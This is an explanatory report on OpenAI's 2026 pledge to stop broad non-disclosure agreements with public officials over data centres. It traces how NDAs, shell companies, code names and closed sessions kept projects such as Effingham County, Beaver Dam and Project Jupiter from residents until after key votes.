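# OpenAI's pledge to stop using broad secrecy agreements with public officials on data centres

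## How a data centre project reaches a town, and who negotiates it

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI pledged to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when it negotiates data centre projects in the United States, with narrow exceptions. The pledge is part of the National Community Compact, a list of commitments published with OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Two days earlier, Democrats, many of them critical of data centres, had won big in the midterm elections, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*.

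A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which someone promises not to reveal specified information. Companies routinely sign them with suppliers and business partners. This report concerns NDAs that bind public officials or public bodies that learn of a data centre project before the public does. "Public official" here means anyone, elected or appointed, who acts for a town, county, state, public utility or public development agency. How much the secrecy matters depends on what officials decide while it lasts, and therefore on the order in which decisions about a project are made.

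A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. Those for AI are very large. OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, near Savannah, needs 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, which the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) compared to the output of almost three nuclear reactors at the state's Plant Vogtle. Neighbours fear that the utility will build power plants and lines for the data centre and spread the cost over everybody's bills. They also worry about water, noise and the loss of open land. *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* (Krugman, 2026) reported that residents and environmental advocates have gone to court over the Effingham campus, citing electricity costs, environmental harm and the lack of public input.

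OpenAI responded to some of these concerns in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), promising to pay the full cost of serving the site and to cool the computers with a closed loop that recirculates its water. A state filing projects that the site will use 30,000 gallons a day, about as much as 100 homes. The project would also bring in tax money, which county officials want to use to abolish county property taxes on homes. But nationally, Gallup found in March 2026 that 71% of US adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, a figure reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

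### Developer, owner, operator and end user

The developer of a data centre acquires the land, seeks the permits and builds it. The owner holds the finished building, the operator runs it from day to day, and the end user is the company whose computing happens inside. One firm can fill all four roles, but most of OpenAI's projects split them among several.

When OpenAI announced its building programme, Stargate, in January 2025, the goal was to secure 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. By April 2026 it had passed that goal, adding more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Two more large agreements followed that summer, for 3.2 gigawatts in Effingham County, Georgia, and about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio. These figures cannot simply be added together, because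 the Georgia figure is the power contracted from the utility, while the Ohio figure counts only the power for the computing equipment. OpenAI does not expect power at either campus before 2028, and it may still trim its nearer-term plans. A day after the pledge, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) described talks inside the company about revising its capacity expectations for 2027 in light of the elections.

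The Ohio project has the clearest division of roles. SB Energy, an energy and data centre company, is the developer, and OpenAI is the end user. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, OpenAI (2026) said in August. An end user can still have considerable influence over what is built. At another SB Energy site, in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI controls the design, according to Tom's Hardware, and in January 2026 it invested $500 million in SB Energy. The end user may not even own the chips it uses. Oracle owns those at OpenAI's New Mexico campus, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Effingham County, OpenAI is designing and developing the project itself, but it has not settled the financing or the operating model.

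A county official may therefore be negotiating with someone who works for a developer, a landowner or a utility, and who may not be free to name the end user.

### From site search to tax deal

Large projects tend to go through the same steps, though several often run at once. Effingham County is a good example because reporters at The Current (2026), a coastal Georgia news site, reconstructed the sequence from more than 150 pages of records.

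The search for a site starts with electricity, since few places can supply a gigawatt and the utilities know which ones can. Georgia Power had been briefing counties about data centres since at least February 2025, and on 30 October it arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and Effingham County's development authority. OpenAI had considered sites around the country. Its communications vice president, Aaron McLear, told The Current (2026) that it chose the Effingham site for the utility infrastructure and zoning already in place.

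No public official decides anything about the project at this stage. Residents can influence only the general rules that make a site attractive, without knowing that anyone is looking for one. Effingham had modernised its zoning ordinance in late 2024, adding a ten-page table of what owners may build where, which included data centres. According to AJC, the subject came up in public just once, at a commissioners' retreat in Atlanta in February 2025.

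The developer then secures the land, often starting with an option, a paid right to buy at an agreed price within a set period, so that it can drop the purchase if it cannot get power or permits. It may act through a shell company, which exists for one project and whose name does not show who is behind it. Sellers who do not know that a rich technology firm wants their land have less reason to raise the price. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed proposals in 14 states and often found local officials dealing with what appeared to be shell companies. In Effingham, the county's contract was with Octans GA LLC, a Delaware affiliate of OpenAI.

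A private land sale needs no official's consent, so residents have no say in it. If a public body owns part of the land, that body has to agree to the sale. OpenAI bought its Effingham County land from the development authority and a private developer for a total of $773.6 million, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Paid $773.6 Million for Effingham County Land, Records Show* (2026).

The company's first contact with local government is usually through a development agency, a public body whose job is to attract employers. Officials sign the NDA at this stage, and OpenAI insisted that those in Effingham do so while it compared locations. Brandt Herndon, the development authority's chief executive, remained under his NDA until 13 July 2026, eight days before the vote, and until then he spoke to OpenAI by video several times a week. Agency staff decide at this stage whether to pursue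 a project, and residents can do little except ask about it. When some asked at a town hall on 21 April, Herndon said the authority was not actively considering a data centre project, according to the local newspaper.

A resident who suspects more can use the state's public-records law. Every state has one, and it gives people the right to see government documents such as emails, contracts and permit applications. Each law also lets agencies withhold certain material, commonly including trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished cooling design might qualify. The need to take those steps is one reason a company may want an NDA before it shows its plans to a county. A records request also covers only what officials have written down, and The Current found that officials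 in Effingham deliberately put few details of the talks in writing.

Most decisions about power are made outside the town. OpenAI negotiated with Georgia Power separately, and county officials did not see those talks. The resulting draft contract, about 100 pages long, went to the state's Public Service Commission on 15 July. The commission's five elected members may review the contract but cannot veto it, and its terms are not public. The commission had made its larger decision in December 2025, when it approved the utility's plan to expand for data centres. Residents can influence their bills through such commissions' hearings and elections, but new commissioners may take office too late to affect a decision. Georgia voters, angry about power costs, had just elected two new commissioners, who took office eleven days after that approval. Water is more often a local matter, with a town or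 county utility deciding whether it can serve the site and the state issuing any permit to draw from a river or aquifer.

Local officials control tax incentives more directly than any other part of the bargain. Herndon and the county manager, Tim Callanan, worked out a payment in lieu of taxes, in which a company pays an agreed annual sum instead of the ordinary property tax. OpenAI will pay half the normal charge on its building and equipment, at 2026 rates, for 15 years, and the authority expects this to bring in about $870 million. Because the campus stays off the county's list of taxable property, the schools also keep a state grant for districts with a small tax base, which helped persuade a sceptical superintendent.

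The authority's board has the final word on such a deal, and residents can lobby its members if they know about it. Lobbying might have had some effect in this case. Shortly before the vote, OpenAI raised its offer of community grants from $20 million to $80 million, according to a person familiar with the talks, so the terms were still changing while the public knew nothing of them.

### Rezoning, hearing and vote

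If the land is not zoned for a data centre, the developer must request a rezoning. An elected body, such as a township board or county commission, decides on the request, usually after advice from a planning commission and a public hearing where anyone may speak. Residents normally have the most influence at this stage, because the officials they address can refuse the request.

A town's refusal may not hold, though. Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4–1 in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for a project backed by OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital. Two days later, JBizNews recounts, the developer and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning", meaning that the township had unreasonably barred a legitimate use of land. The township had no industrial land, which weakened its defence. According to Fortune (2026), its lawyers advised that the project could probably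 go ahead even if the township won, for example through a partnership with the University of Michigan, which local zoning does not bind in the same way. A long court fight would have been expensive and might have won nothing. Within weeks the township signed a consent agreement that let the project proceed.

Effingham County's 2024 table allowed data centres on the site "by right", so OpenAI needed no rezoning and the county held no rezoning hearing. Residents point out that the NDAs covered only OpenAI's project, and that commissioners could have held a public discussion about data centres more broadly. Callanan disagrees. He told AJC that the county's industrial zoning rules were already strict enough to protect people.

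State open-meetings laws require public bodies to announce their meetings beforehand and deliberate in public. They allow closed sessions for some matters, typically ones such as buying land. Georgia's law lets an agency negotiate confidentially, but the agency must vote in an open meeting to approve any deal that affects public revenue.

The development authority met on Tuesday 21 July 2026, two days ahead of its routine schedule. OpenAI chose the date, according to two people familiar with the planning. Three business days before the meeting, the authority emailed notice to seven people and posted a copy on its building, but not on its website. The agenda listed the deal under a code name, "Project Gateway". Three OpenAI representatives attended, but nobody from the general public did. The board approved the deal unanimously, and OpenAI announced it the next day. The day after that, more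 than 500 people packed the company's open house while hundreds more protested outside, the Effingham Herald reported.

### What remains open after the vote

The public process continued after the deal was approved. Georgia requires a state review of very large developments, for which local officials submit forms on tax revenue, water demand, traffic and the surrounding environment (The Current, 2026). The review takes about 45 days, and the state can ask for more information before it lets a project proceed.

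The county commission also has to approve the site plan, which sets where the buildings go and how the developer will shield the neighbours. Residents can still win concessions on details at this stage. In early November commissioner Roger Burdette asked for clearer assurances on noise, and the commission put off its vote, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). Burdette, who did not oppose the project, had known of the deal before July and had kept quiet for fear of scaring OpenAI away, though no NDA bound him. On 17 November the commissioners approved the plan unanimously and postponed until January any decision on a moratorium on future data centres, as Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026) reported. The project needs more approvals before construction, which OpenAI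 wants to begin in early 2027.

The other route is through the courts. One lawsuit asks a judge to declare the site's data centre zoning invalid (Lee, 2026, *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*). Another challenges the secrecy around the project and asks the judge to void key parts of the deal (Lee, 2026, *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center*). In October, plaintiffs asked for a ruling without a trial, alleging that the development authority broke open-meetings and public-records laws in handling the land deal (Effingham Herald, 2026, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*).

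Developers sometimes start building before they have every permit. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage Data Centers' construction of a campus for OpenAI was well under way by mid-October 2026, when the campus's power supplier, VoltaGrid, had a state permit for less than half of the electricity it needs. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the state permitted the full plant, with 620 gas engines, on 19 November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had said during the campaign that she would pause all data centre permits until new safeguards were in place.

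## How non-disclosure agreements keep a project from the public

Brandt Herndon's non-disclosure agreement barred him from discussing OpenAI's plans for Effingham County until eight days before his board voted on them. The restrictions in such agreements depend on their wording, which is now public for several of them.

Fort Bend County's *Nondisclosure Agreement* (2019), a blank form from the agenda of a Texas county, is for business projects in general and does not mention data centres. But judging by passages quoted in the Arizona Daily Star, it defines confidential information in almost the same words as a 2023 agreement between Pima County, Arizona, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. That agreement concerned Project Blue, a plan for up to ten data centres near Tucson.

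New Mexico State University's *Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025) is milder. The university signed it with BorderPlex Digital Assets, a developer of Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico planned for OpenAI and Oracle. The two sides wanted to exchange information for a study of the area's brackish groundwater.

### The clauses of an agreement

Only the government signs the Texas form. It promises secrecy to "a company" that is considering a project in the area, and the company gives its name and address later. One employee can sign for a government. Pima County's procurement director signed the Amazon agreement, and the manager of Doña Ana County, New Mexico, signed two NDAs with Project Jupiter's developers. In Louisiana, officials signed as individuals. Those who signed for one data centre included at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that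 negotiated the deal, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

Officials do not always know whether an NDA binds them. Doña Ana County commissioner Gloria Gameros believed the county's NDAs covered her because staff had told her so. The county attorney, Cari Neill, said they did not, because the county manager could bind only himself and the staff (Haussamen, 2025, *County releases Project Jupiter NDAs as pressure mounts*). Pima County supervisor Matt Heinz told NBC News that he learned of his obligations when a developer's spokesperson phoned to accuse him of breaking them.

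The definition of confidential information determines how much these people must keep secret. The Texas form covers all nonpublic information about the company that the company has marked confidential, or that an official should reasonably have recognised as confidential. An official who is unsure will probably treat everything as secret. The definition also seems to cover more than the papers the company hands over. A county's own estimate of a project's water use is information about the company, and the form exempts the county's work only if the county did it without reference to anything confidential. The other exemptions are for information that is already public, that the agency already had, or that it obtained legitimately from someone else.

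The Pima County agreement explicitly covered the existence of any discussions between the parties, so an official who followed it could not confirm that there was a project. The county also agreed not to tell its own staff who the end user was unless the law required it, according to Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025).

The New Mexico university's agreement protects only material that one side has labelled as proprietary, so an official can tell from a page whether it is secret. Neither side may label a page without believing in good faith that the label is accurate. Spoken information is protected only if the speaker identifies it as proprietary at the time and sends a written summary within 30 business days.

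Broad NDAs seem to be common, at least in Virginia. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington collected NDAs from local governments there. They had expected narrow promises to protect a company's technology, but found bans on sharing "non-public information" that could include almost anything (Haussamen, 2025, *Why are government agencies signing Project Jupiter NDAs?*). The agreements often cover a development's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name (Uphaus, *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*).

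Secrecy can outlast the negotiations by years. The Texas form runs for three years, then renews automatically until one side gives 90 days' notice. The duty of secrecy continues for at least five years after that, and possibly forever for information that has not legitimately become public. The New Mexico university must protect each piece of information for five years after receiving it. Pima County promised to conceal Amazon's role for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. None of these periods depends on when the public or its representatives vote. Some NDAs end earlier. Mike McEvoy, who runs the Western Virginia Water Authority, said in WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) that the authority's previous NDAs had ended when the company announced its project. Its NDA for a Google data centre was the first to continue after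 the announcement.

Most of these agreements also require the agency to warn the company before releasing anything. The Texas form has no clause specifically about residents' requests, but it lets the agency disclose information to comply with a government order. The agency must normally give the company enough notice to go to court first, and must try to get confidential treatment for whatever it discloses. Pima County could release what the records law required, but had to give Amazon ten days' notice. New Mexico State University, a public university, must notify BorderPlex and provide "reasonable aid and assistance" if the company decides to fight the disclosure.

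Agencies can negotiate this clause. In Doña Ana County, Neill changed the developers' proposed wording so that the county had to comply with the records law "to the fullest extent". Staff still consulted the companies about information that the law let the county withhold, and usually got an answer within two days. Neill said the companies sometimes agreed to release it.

Neither the Texas form nor the university's agreement sets a fine for breach, but the Texas agency acknowledges that a breach could cause the company irreparable harm, for which money might not be an adequate remedy. That helps the company if it asks a judge for an injunction against further disclosure. The agency must also return or destroy the company's documents on request, which would leave less for a resident to find later.

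### Code names, shell companies and closed sessions

An NDA alone cannot hide a project that needs a public vote, because the agenda and the contract have to call the project something. Developers use code names and shell companies to get around this. The best-documented example is Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people where Meta is building a $1 billion data centre. Wisconsin Watch reconstructed what happened there.

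On 1 December 2023, the city's development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC. The agreement mentioned only a "project" and barred the corporation from disclosing that the project existed. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. Both votes were public, but neither the agendas nor the minutes mentioned a data centre. The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after signing the NDA, without naming the company. A news report identified Meta that April, and Meta confirmed it eight months later.

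A Beaver Dam resident could have read every agenda without learning what the council was doing. The use of two shell companies made the project even harder to follow, because someone who had heard of Balloonist would have had no reason to notice a vote about Degas.

Balloonist also signed an NDA with Menomonie, on the other side of the state, in February 2024. Two months later the city council redefined "warehousing" in its land-use rules to include data centres, more than a year before the city announced a proposal for one. When the city considered a development agreement with Balloonist, the council papers published before the meeting omitted the text, but officials added it in a later version, according to the local site Eye on Dunn.

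A project can have several code names. The Louisiana NDAs referred to "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", and the developer, Applied Digital, now calls the same campus Delta Forge 1.

Closed sessions keep the discussions themselves from the public. Council members and town employees in New Carlisle, Indiana, met Amazon in a closed session, and those who attended signed NDAs. After a resident complained, the state's public access counselor, Jennifer Ruby, found that the town had kept no signed copies. The missing copies made it harder for the resident to learn which officials had promised secrecy. In *Opinion of the Public Access Counselor*, Ruby suggested asking for the record of who had attended the session.

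If a local government leaves elected officials out of the talks, it may not need to hold even a closed session. Open-meetings laws generally apply when a quorum, the number of members needed to make a decision, discusses public business. In Doña Ana County, a quorum is three of the five commissioners, so staff could negotiate privately where three commissioners could not. Neill said the county did not share confidential information with commissioners because it assumed that anything it told them would become public. Commissioner Manuel Sanchez said part of him wished they had been included.

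The first of the county's NDAs took effect on 28 May 2025. Several commissioners said they heard no specifics until mid-August, and the commission first discussed the project publicly on 26 August. Commissioners and the public first saw the proposed agreements on Monday 15 September, with a vote due that Friday. Some of the agreements were still drafts, and others had blank pages. At the hearing, commissioner Susana Chaparro complained that the board had received hundreds of pages only days earlier, according to the *Motion for Stay* (2025), a court filing in the dispute that followed. Residents' groups and the nearby city of Sunland Park had asked for more time. Neill replied that a delay would amount to a refusal because the companies would go elsewhere. The commission approved the incentives 4–1.

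An environmental group later sued, alleging that commissioners also held an unlawful closed session at that meeting, according to the New Mexico Foundation for Open Government's *Complaint to Enforce the Inspection of Public Records Act* (2026).

### What a public-records request can still uncover

In general, a public body cannot sign away its duties under a public-records law. The Texas Attorney General ruled this way when Google claimed that an agreement made its information confidential. Cardinal News (2025) reported that a judge in Roanoke, Virginia, reached the same conclusion in a case about licence-plate cameras. Amanda Lavin, legal director of New Mexico's Foundation for Open Government, called the matter "a fairly straightforward issue".

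NAIOP's *Public records issues and solutions in data center deals*, written by two lawyers for the commercial property industry, advises companies not to demand secrecy where the state's records law provides no exemption. It notes that the NDA itself is usually a public record. Its main advice is to keep sensitive information out of public files. For example, a company can show officials a document on a video call without sending a copy, or work through a special-purpose company. It can also negotiate with a chamber of commerce acting for the local government, although some states' records laws also cover such organisations.

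A project stays secret because officials never receive a document, the law exempts it from disclosure, or officials are reluctant to release it. The exemptions vary considerably between states.

Kentucky has one of the more generous exemptions for companies. It covers records about where a business might locate until the business's interest in coming to the state has been publicly disclosed. NBC News asked the city of Maysville for NDAs and studies of water and energy use concerning a proposed data centre in surrounding Mason County. The city refused, and NBC appealed to the state's attorney general.

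The Kentucky Attorney General's decision *25-ORD-332* (2025) allowed the city to withhold the NDAs, though it found that the city had broken the law by not saying that it had none of the requested studies and by not properly explaining its refusal. The exemption applied even though local officials had acknowledged that an unnamed company was considering the county. NBC suggested blacking out the company's name, but the Attorney General's office replied that the exemption protects the whole record. In practice, a company can prolong the secrecy by not announcing its interest, even when the project is widely discussed in the county.

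Indiana's law lets agencies withhold records of negotiations with prospective businesses, and forbids them to release trade secrets unless another law or a court requires it. In the New Carlisle case, the resident asked for information about Amazon's water use, and Ruby concluded in September 2025 that the town could reasonably withhold it as a trade secret. She relied partly on a 2012 order in which the state's utility regulator treated General Motors' water use as confidential. She had not seen the withheld documents, and she inferred that the figures were secret and valuable partly because both companies had called such figures trade secrets. Her opinion is advisory, and a court might have asked for more evidence.

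An NDA cannot create an exemption, but under a rule like Indiana's, a company can use one as evidence that it took steps to keep the information secret.

A Virginia court examined the same kind of information much more closely. In June 2025, officials in Botetourt County announced that Google had bought 312 acres for a possible data centre. The Western Virginia Water Authority released its contracts for the project but blacked out the expected water use, citing an exemption for "proprietary information". Henri Gendreau, founder of the local news site The Roanoke Rambler, paid $86 in filing fees and took the authority to court. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government lists the case as Gendreau v. McEvoy.

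Google senior director Aaron McGarry stated in an affidavit that competitors could use the water-use figures to infer the project's size, design and planned expansions, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret*. Gendreau responded that Google already publishes the water use of its individual data centres in its annual sustainability reports. He also argued that the figure did not belong to Google because it was a public agency's estimate of how much public water the agency would supply.

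Judge Leisa Ciaffone ruled for Gendreau on 5 November 2025. She reasoned that "proprietary" information, in the ordinary meaning of the word, is something a company owns, and that Google did not own an estimate of its water use. The authority had promised to publish actual use once Google became a customer, but Ciaffone wrote that telling the public "when the ink is dry on the deal is useless".

The state's appeals court twice declined to put the ruling on hold. Facing a possible contempt hearing, the authority released the contracts in late February 2026, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*. The contracts provided for 2 million gallons of water a day, with a possible increase to 8 million. The authority's largest existing customer, a Coca-Cola bottling plant, used about 260,000 gallons a day.

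The ruling has limited reach because it came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and because it depended on the meaning of "proprietary". Google's argument about competitors might have been stronger under Indiana's trade-secret rule. The victory also came late, since the authority had approved the contracts in September, five months before it released the figures, and a leaked draft had already revealed them in July. Information about the site's power supply was still secret in February, and the electric utility, Appalachian Power, confirmed that it had also signed an NDA.

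Few residents will go to court, so public access depends largely on how officials interpret the law. Pima County mistakenly gave Arizona Luminaria a memo that named Amazon, then cited the NDA when it refused to give the same memo to the Arizona Daily Star. Doña Ana County normally publishes the documents behind each agenda item, but for Project Jupiter's bond application it published a sheet saying that it had withheld the document to protect trade secrets and that people could request a redacted copy.

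The local water utility was less worried. It signed an NDA with Stack Infrastructure, another of the project's developers, only after adding that it would obey the records law. Its lawyer, Adán Trujillo, told the utility's board that this made the agreement mostly symbolic, and that the company was responsible for not handing over anything it wanted to keep private.

### The reasons for secrecy, and how long each one lasts

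Companies and officials give several reasons for these agreements. Most of the reasons justify some temporary secrecy, but they do not all apply to the same information or for the same length of time.

Keeping land prices down is a good reason for a short period of secrecy. The developer benefits from secrecy until it has options or contracts for all the parcels it needs. Sellers and brokers are the main people who must keep quiet, though an official could also reveal the plan. Microsoft, which has stopped using NDAs with local governments as its default, still uses them when it buys land privately, according to GeekWire. Secrecy does not always mean low prices. In Mason County, the unnamed company offered 20 landowners significantly more than market value. They might have asked for even more if they had known who was buying, but they could not do so after signing.

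Competitors are a more lasting concern. Tricia Braun, who leads the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a company does not want its rivals to know where it is going, what it is doing or how fast. An unpublished cooling design may deserve protection for as long as it remains valuable, but a developer that needs a rezoning or a permit has to reveal the site to get it. Braun thinks the public should hear about a proposal once it is ready for elected officials to consider, after staff have checked the zoning, power and water.

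The hard cases are total water and power use. Residents need these figures before the vote to judge what a project will do to their water supply or their bills, though Google may be right that a competitor could learn something from them. A county could publish the totals and still withhold the engineering behind them.

Some security information should never become public, such as the position of cameras or the weak points of a control system. Residents rarely need it, and a narrow exemption can protect it without an NDA that also covers the name of the end user. But officials may apply the exemption too widely. In June 2026, the New Mexico Foundation for Open Government sued Doña Ana County for withholding 29 emails found in a search for Project Jupiter's construction drawings, inspection reports and permits. The county had cited an exemption for emergency response plans that could help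 someone carry out a terrorist attack. According to the complaint, the county never explained how the emails fit that description, and state guidance limits the exemption to actual response plans.

Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, said his company uses NDAs mainly because of securities law. Applied Digital is publicly traded, and a new campus can affect its share price. People who know about a campus before the company announces it could break insider-trading rules by buying shares. Cummins said that local officials often do not understand those rules and that an NDA protects them. He also admitted that NDAs feel "sneaky to people" and said he would love to get away from them.

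This reason applies only until the project is announced, since anyone may trade on public information. It also applies only where a listed company is involved, though that could be the developer, the end user or one of their partners. An NDA does not stop anyone from trading. WBHM (2026) reported that Julia Letlow, a member of Congress from Louisiana, signed one with a Meta shell company in 2024 and began buying shares in Meta and Nvidia within months. She disclosed the trades more than a year later, although the legal deadline is 45 days. The timing does not prove that she used confidential information. A clear warning and a ban on trading the company's shares would address insider trading more directly than barring officials from telling constituents about water.

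Officials worry most about competition from other towns. Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, said her agency's work "just doesn't happen" without NDAs. She argued that they make companies more forthcoming and allow more people to join the discussions. John Estill, the Mason County attorney, similarly said that the county's leaders would rather not sign, but that signing was the only way for elected officials to stay informed.

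This argument has some merit, because an official who refuses to sign may learn nothing until the formal application arrives. But secrecy also gives the company an advantage, because it knows what every town has offered, while each town knows only its own offer and may have to take the company's word that others are still competing. Concealing a bid from rival towns makes some sense while the bidding is open, but much less once the town and the company have agreed on terms and the board is about to vote.

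Some large deals have gone ahead without NDAs. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, parish president Kenny Havard chose not to use them for a $10 billion data centre, and the parish posted its water and power agreements, land appraisals and final contract online. Havard thinks an NDA is necessary only if a company will share proprietary information, and that land sales and tax incentives should be public. Port Washington, Wisconsin, did not sign one for its $15 billion OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage Data Centers campus either, as its mayor, Ted Neitzke, boasted at a public forum (Kertscher, 2026). Two examples cannot show that every company would accept a deal without an NDA.

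But refusing an NDA does not guarantee openness. Some Port Washington residents tried to recall Neitzke, accusing him of secrecy. In DeForest, another Wisconsin community without an NDA, staff discussed strategy with a developer for seven months before announcing a $12 billion proposal.

Another reason for the secrecy is that publicity attracts opponents. Tyler McHugh, director of Mason County's industrial development authority, said he would gladly tell everyone what he knew about the project, but people would put it on Facebook and it would become "a huge mess", which companies do not want to deal with. Michael LaFaive of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, believes the real effect of NDAs is to protect companies' potential "big paydays" from unwelcome publicity. For that to work, the secrecy has to last until the vote, when it is too late for residents to change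 the terms.

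## How often officials have signed, and what happened where they did

There is no national count of data centre NDAs. Most come to light only when somebody files a public-records request, so the best figures are from a few states where reporters or academics filed them systematically.

### The counts

Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby, who studied the wording of Virginia's agreements, also sent requests to every locality in the state with an existing or proposed data centre. Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one NDA with a data centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Some later news reports describe this as 25 of 31 projects, which is a different claim because a county can host a dozen data centres and have signed an NDA for only one.

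The true number could be a little higher or lower. One county told the researchers that its officials had signed with a major technology firm but had kept no copy, and Bonds and Newby, quoted by Haussamen, suspect an undercount for reasons like this. But some of the agreements may have nothing to do with data centres. Uphaus reported that when Newby and another student first collected NDAs around Fredericksburg, they noted that Amazon might have wanted some of its agreements for warehouses.

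Reporters for the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025) asked all 12 Minnesota cities with a known data centre proposal whether anyone in their governments had signed an NDA. Someone had in eight of them. Two counties, a school district and at least one state agency had also signed. Any count like this one misses proposals that officials are still keeping secret, so it is too low by an unknown amount.

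Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026) covered the seven major projects then pending in the state, worth more than $57 billion in total, and found NDAs for four of them. That count groups together agreements that hid very different things. Beaver Dam's NDA concealed the project's existence. Six months after Kenosha signed an NDA with Microsoft, news reports said the company's name was still confidential. Janesville signed its NDA two months after announcing that developers had approached it, so residents knew about the plan before the secrecy began.

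NDAs were much rarer in Pennsylvania, at least outside the biggest projects. The Center Square, a news service, sent records requests to 30 municipalities (Turner 2026, *‘Out of the conversation’*). Local officials or staff had signed NDAs for four of the nine data centres on Governor Josh Shapiro's "fast track" list for state permits. A fifth municipality, Kline Township, stopped responding. The Center Square chose the other municipalities largely at random, and nearly all of those said they had signed nothing. In one exception, eight officials and employees of Lower Mount Bethel Township signed an agreement with Talen Energy, but Talen never signed it, so it never took effect.

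The difference probably has to do with who was behind the projects. Amazon and Oracle both appear in the fast-track agreements, while a developer that has not yet found a customer has no end user to keep secret. If that is the reason, the high rates in other states may partly reflect how many large companies were building there.

Asking only municipalities can also miss NDAs signed at other levels of government. Larry Padora, who chairs the Schuylkill County commissioners, signed one before a meeting about Kline Township's data centre, according to Huangpu (2026), in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*. The county's lawyer had told him and the company that the agreement would be unenforceable because of the state's records law. Padora said the only confidential thing he learned was that the end user was Amazon. He still kept the name to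 himself until the announcement. Huangpu found at least eight NDAs signed by township, county and state officials, including the state's economic development secretary.

NBC News did the broadest review, covering more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In a majority of them, officials had signed NDAs and worked with apparent shell companies, Quartz (2026) reported. Quartz does not give the exact share or explain how NBC chose the proposals. If NBC started with places where people were already complaining about secrecy, the share would be higher than for data centres in general.

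Louisiana's records are among the few figures that show whether the practice is growing, though they cover every kind of project. At least 50 public officials there signed NDAs with the state's economic development agency after Governor Jeff Landry took office in early 2024, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026). No elected official had signed one with the agency in the previous governor's last four years. Some of the new agreements concerned a Hyundai steel mill and a golf tournament. Susan Bourgeois, who runs the agency, called the change a "very intentional decision", so the state was partly responsible for the growth there.

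Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, traces the aggressive use of NDAs to 2018, when Amazon required every city and state competing for its second headquarters to sign one. NDAs are now routine well beyond data centres. Brandt Herndon, who signed one for OpenAI's project in Effingham County, said in the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input* that about 75% of the companies his authority works with require one while they choose a site. Most of the other companies in the industrial park where OpenAI plans to build are in logistics. If Herndon's estimate is typical, the rates in Virginia and Minnesota are about what one would expect for any large industrial project, though a data centre may need more power and water.

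A US Senate investigation may eventually produce a broader count. In *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked state regulators how many confidentiality requests they had received from data centre companies and who had made them, and he asked for copies. The answers could help fill a gap in the state counts, which mostly concern local governments and leave out much of the negotiation over electricity. Blumenthal wanted replies by 20 April, and in September said the investigation was still going on.

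### Four projects, from signature to outcome

In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, the secrecy lasted until after the approval. Applied Digital, the developer, signed its first NDAs with state economic development staff in December 2024. Residents began hearing rumours towards the end of 2025, but when they asked, officials either did not answer or said the details were confidential. In January 2026 the members of the local development board signed NDAs too. The board approved the $3.6 billion project on 23 April, at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May.

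Michigan Public reported that the first real confrontation came at a town hall in June. Officials and company representatives told the crowd that an outside study had found the environmental impact would be negligible, then acknowledged they would not release it. People booed, and some yelled that the officials had signed an NDA. Ralph Hennessy, the board's executive director, later dismissed the critics as "a vocal minority". By August earthmovers were clearing the site, and the first part of the data centre could open in mid-2027.

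Something similar happened in the north-west of the state. Abigail Whittington, a Shreveport resident, heard in November 2025 that a data centre might be coming. She asked her mayor and several state legislators about it, but none gave her an answer, and all had signed NDAs. On 23 February 2026 the governor announced that Amazon would build a $12 billion complex there.

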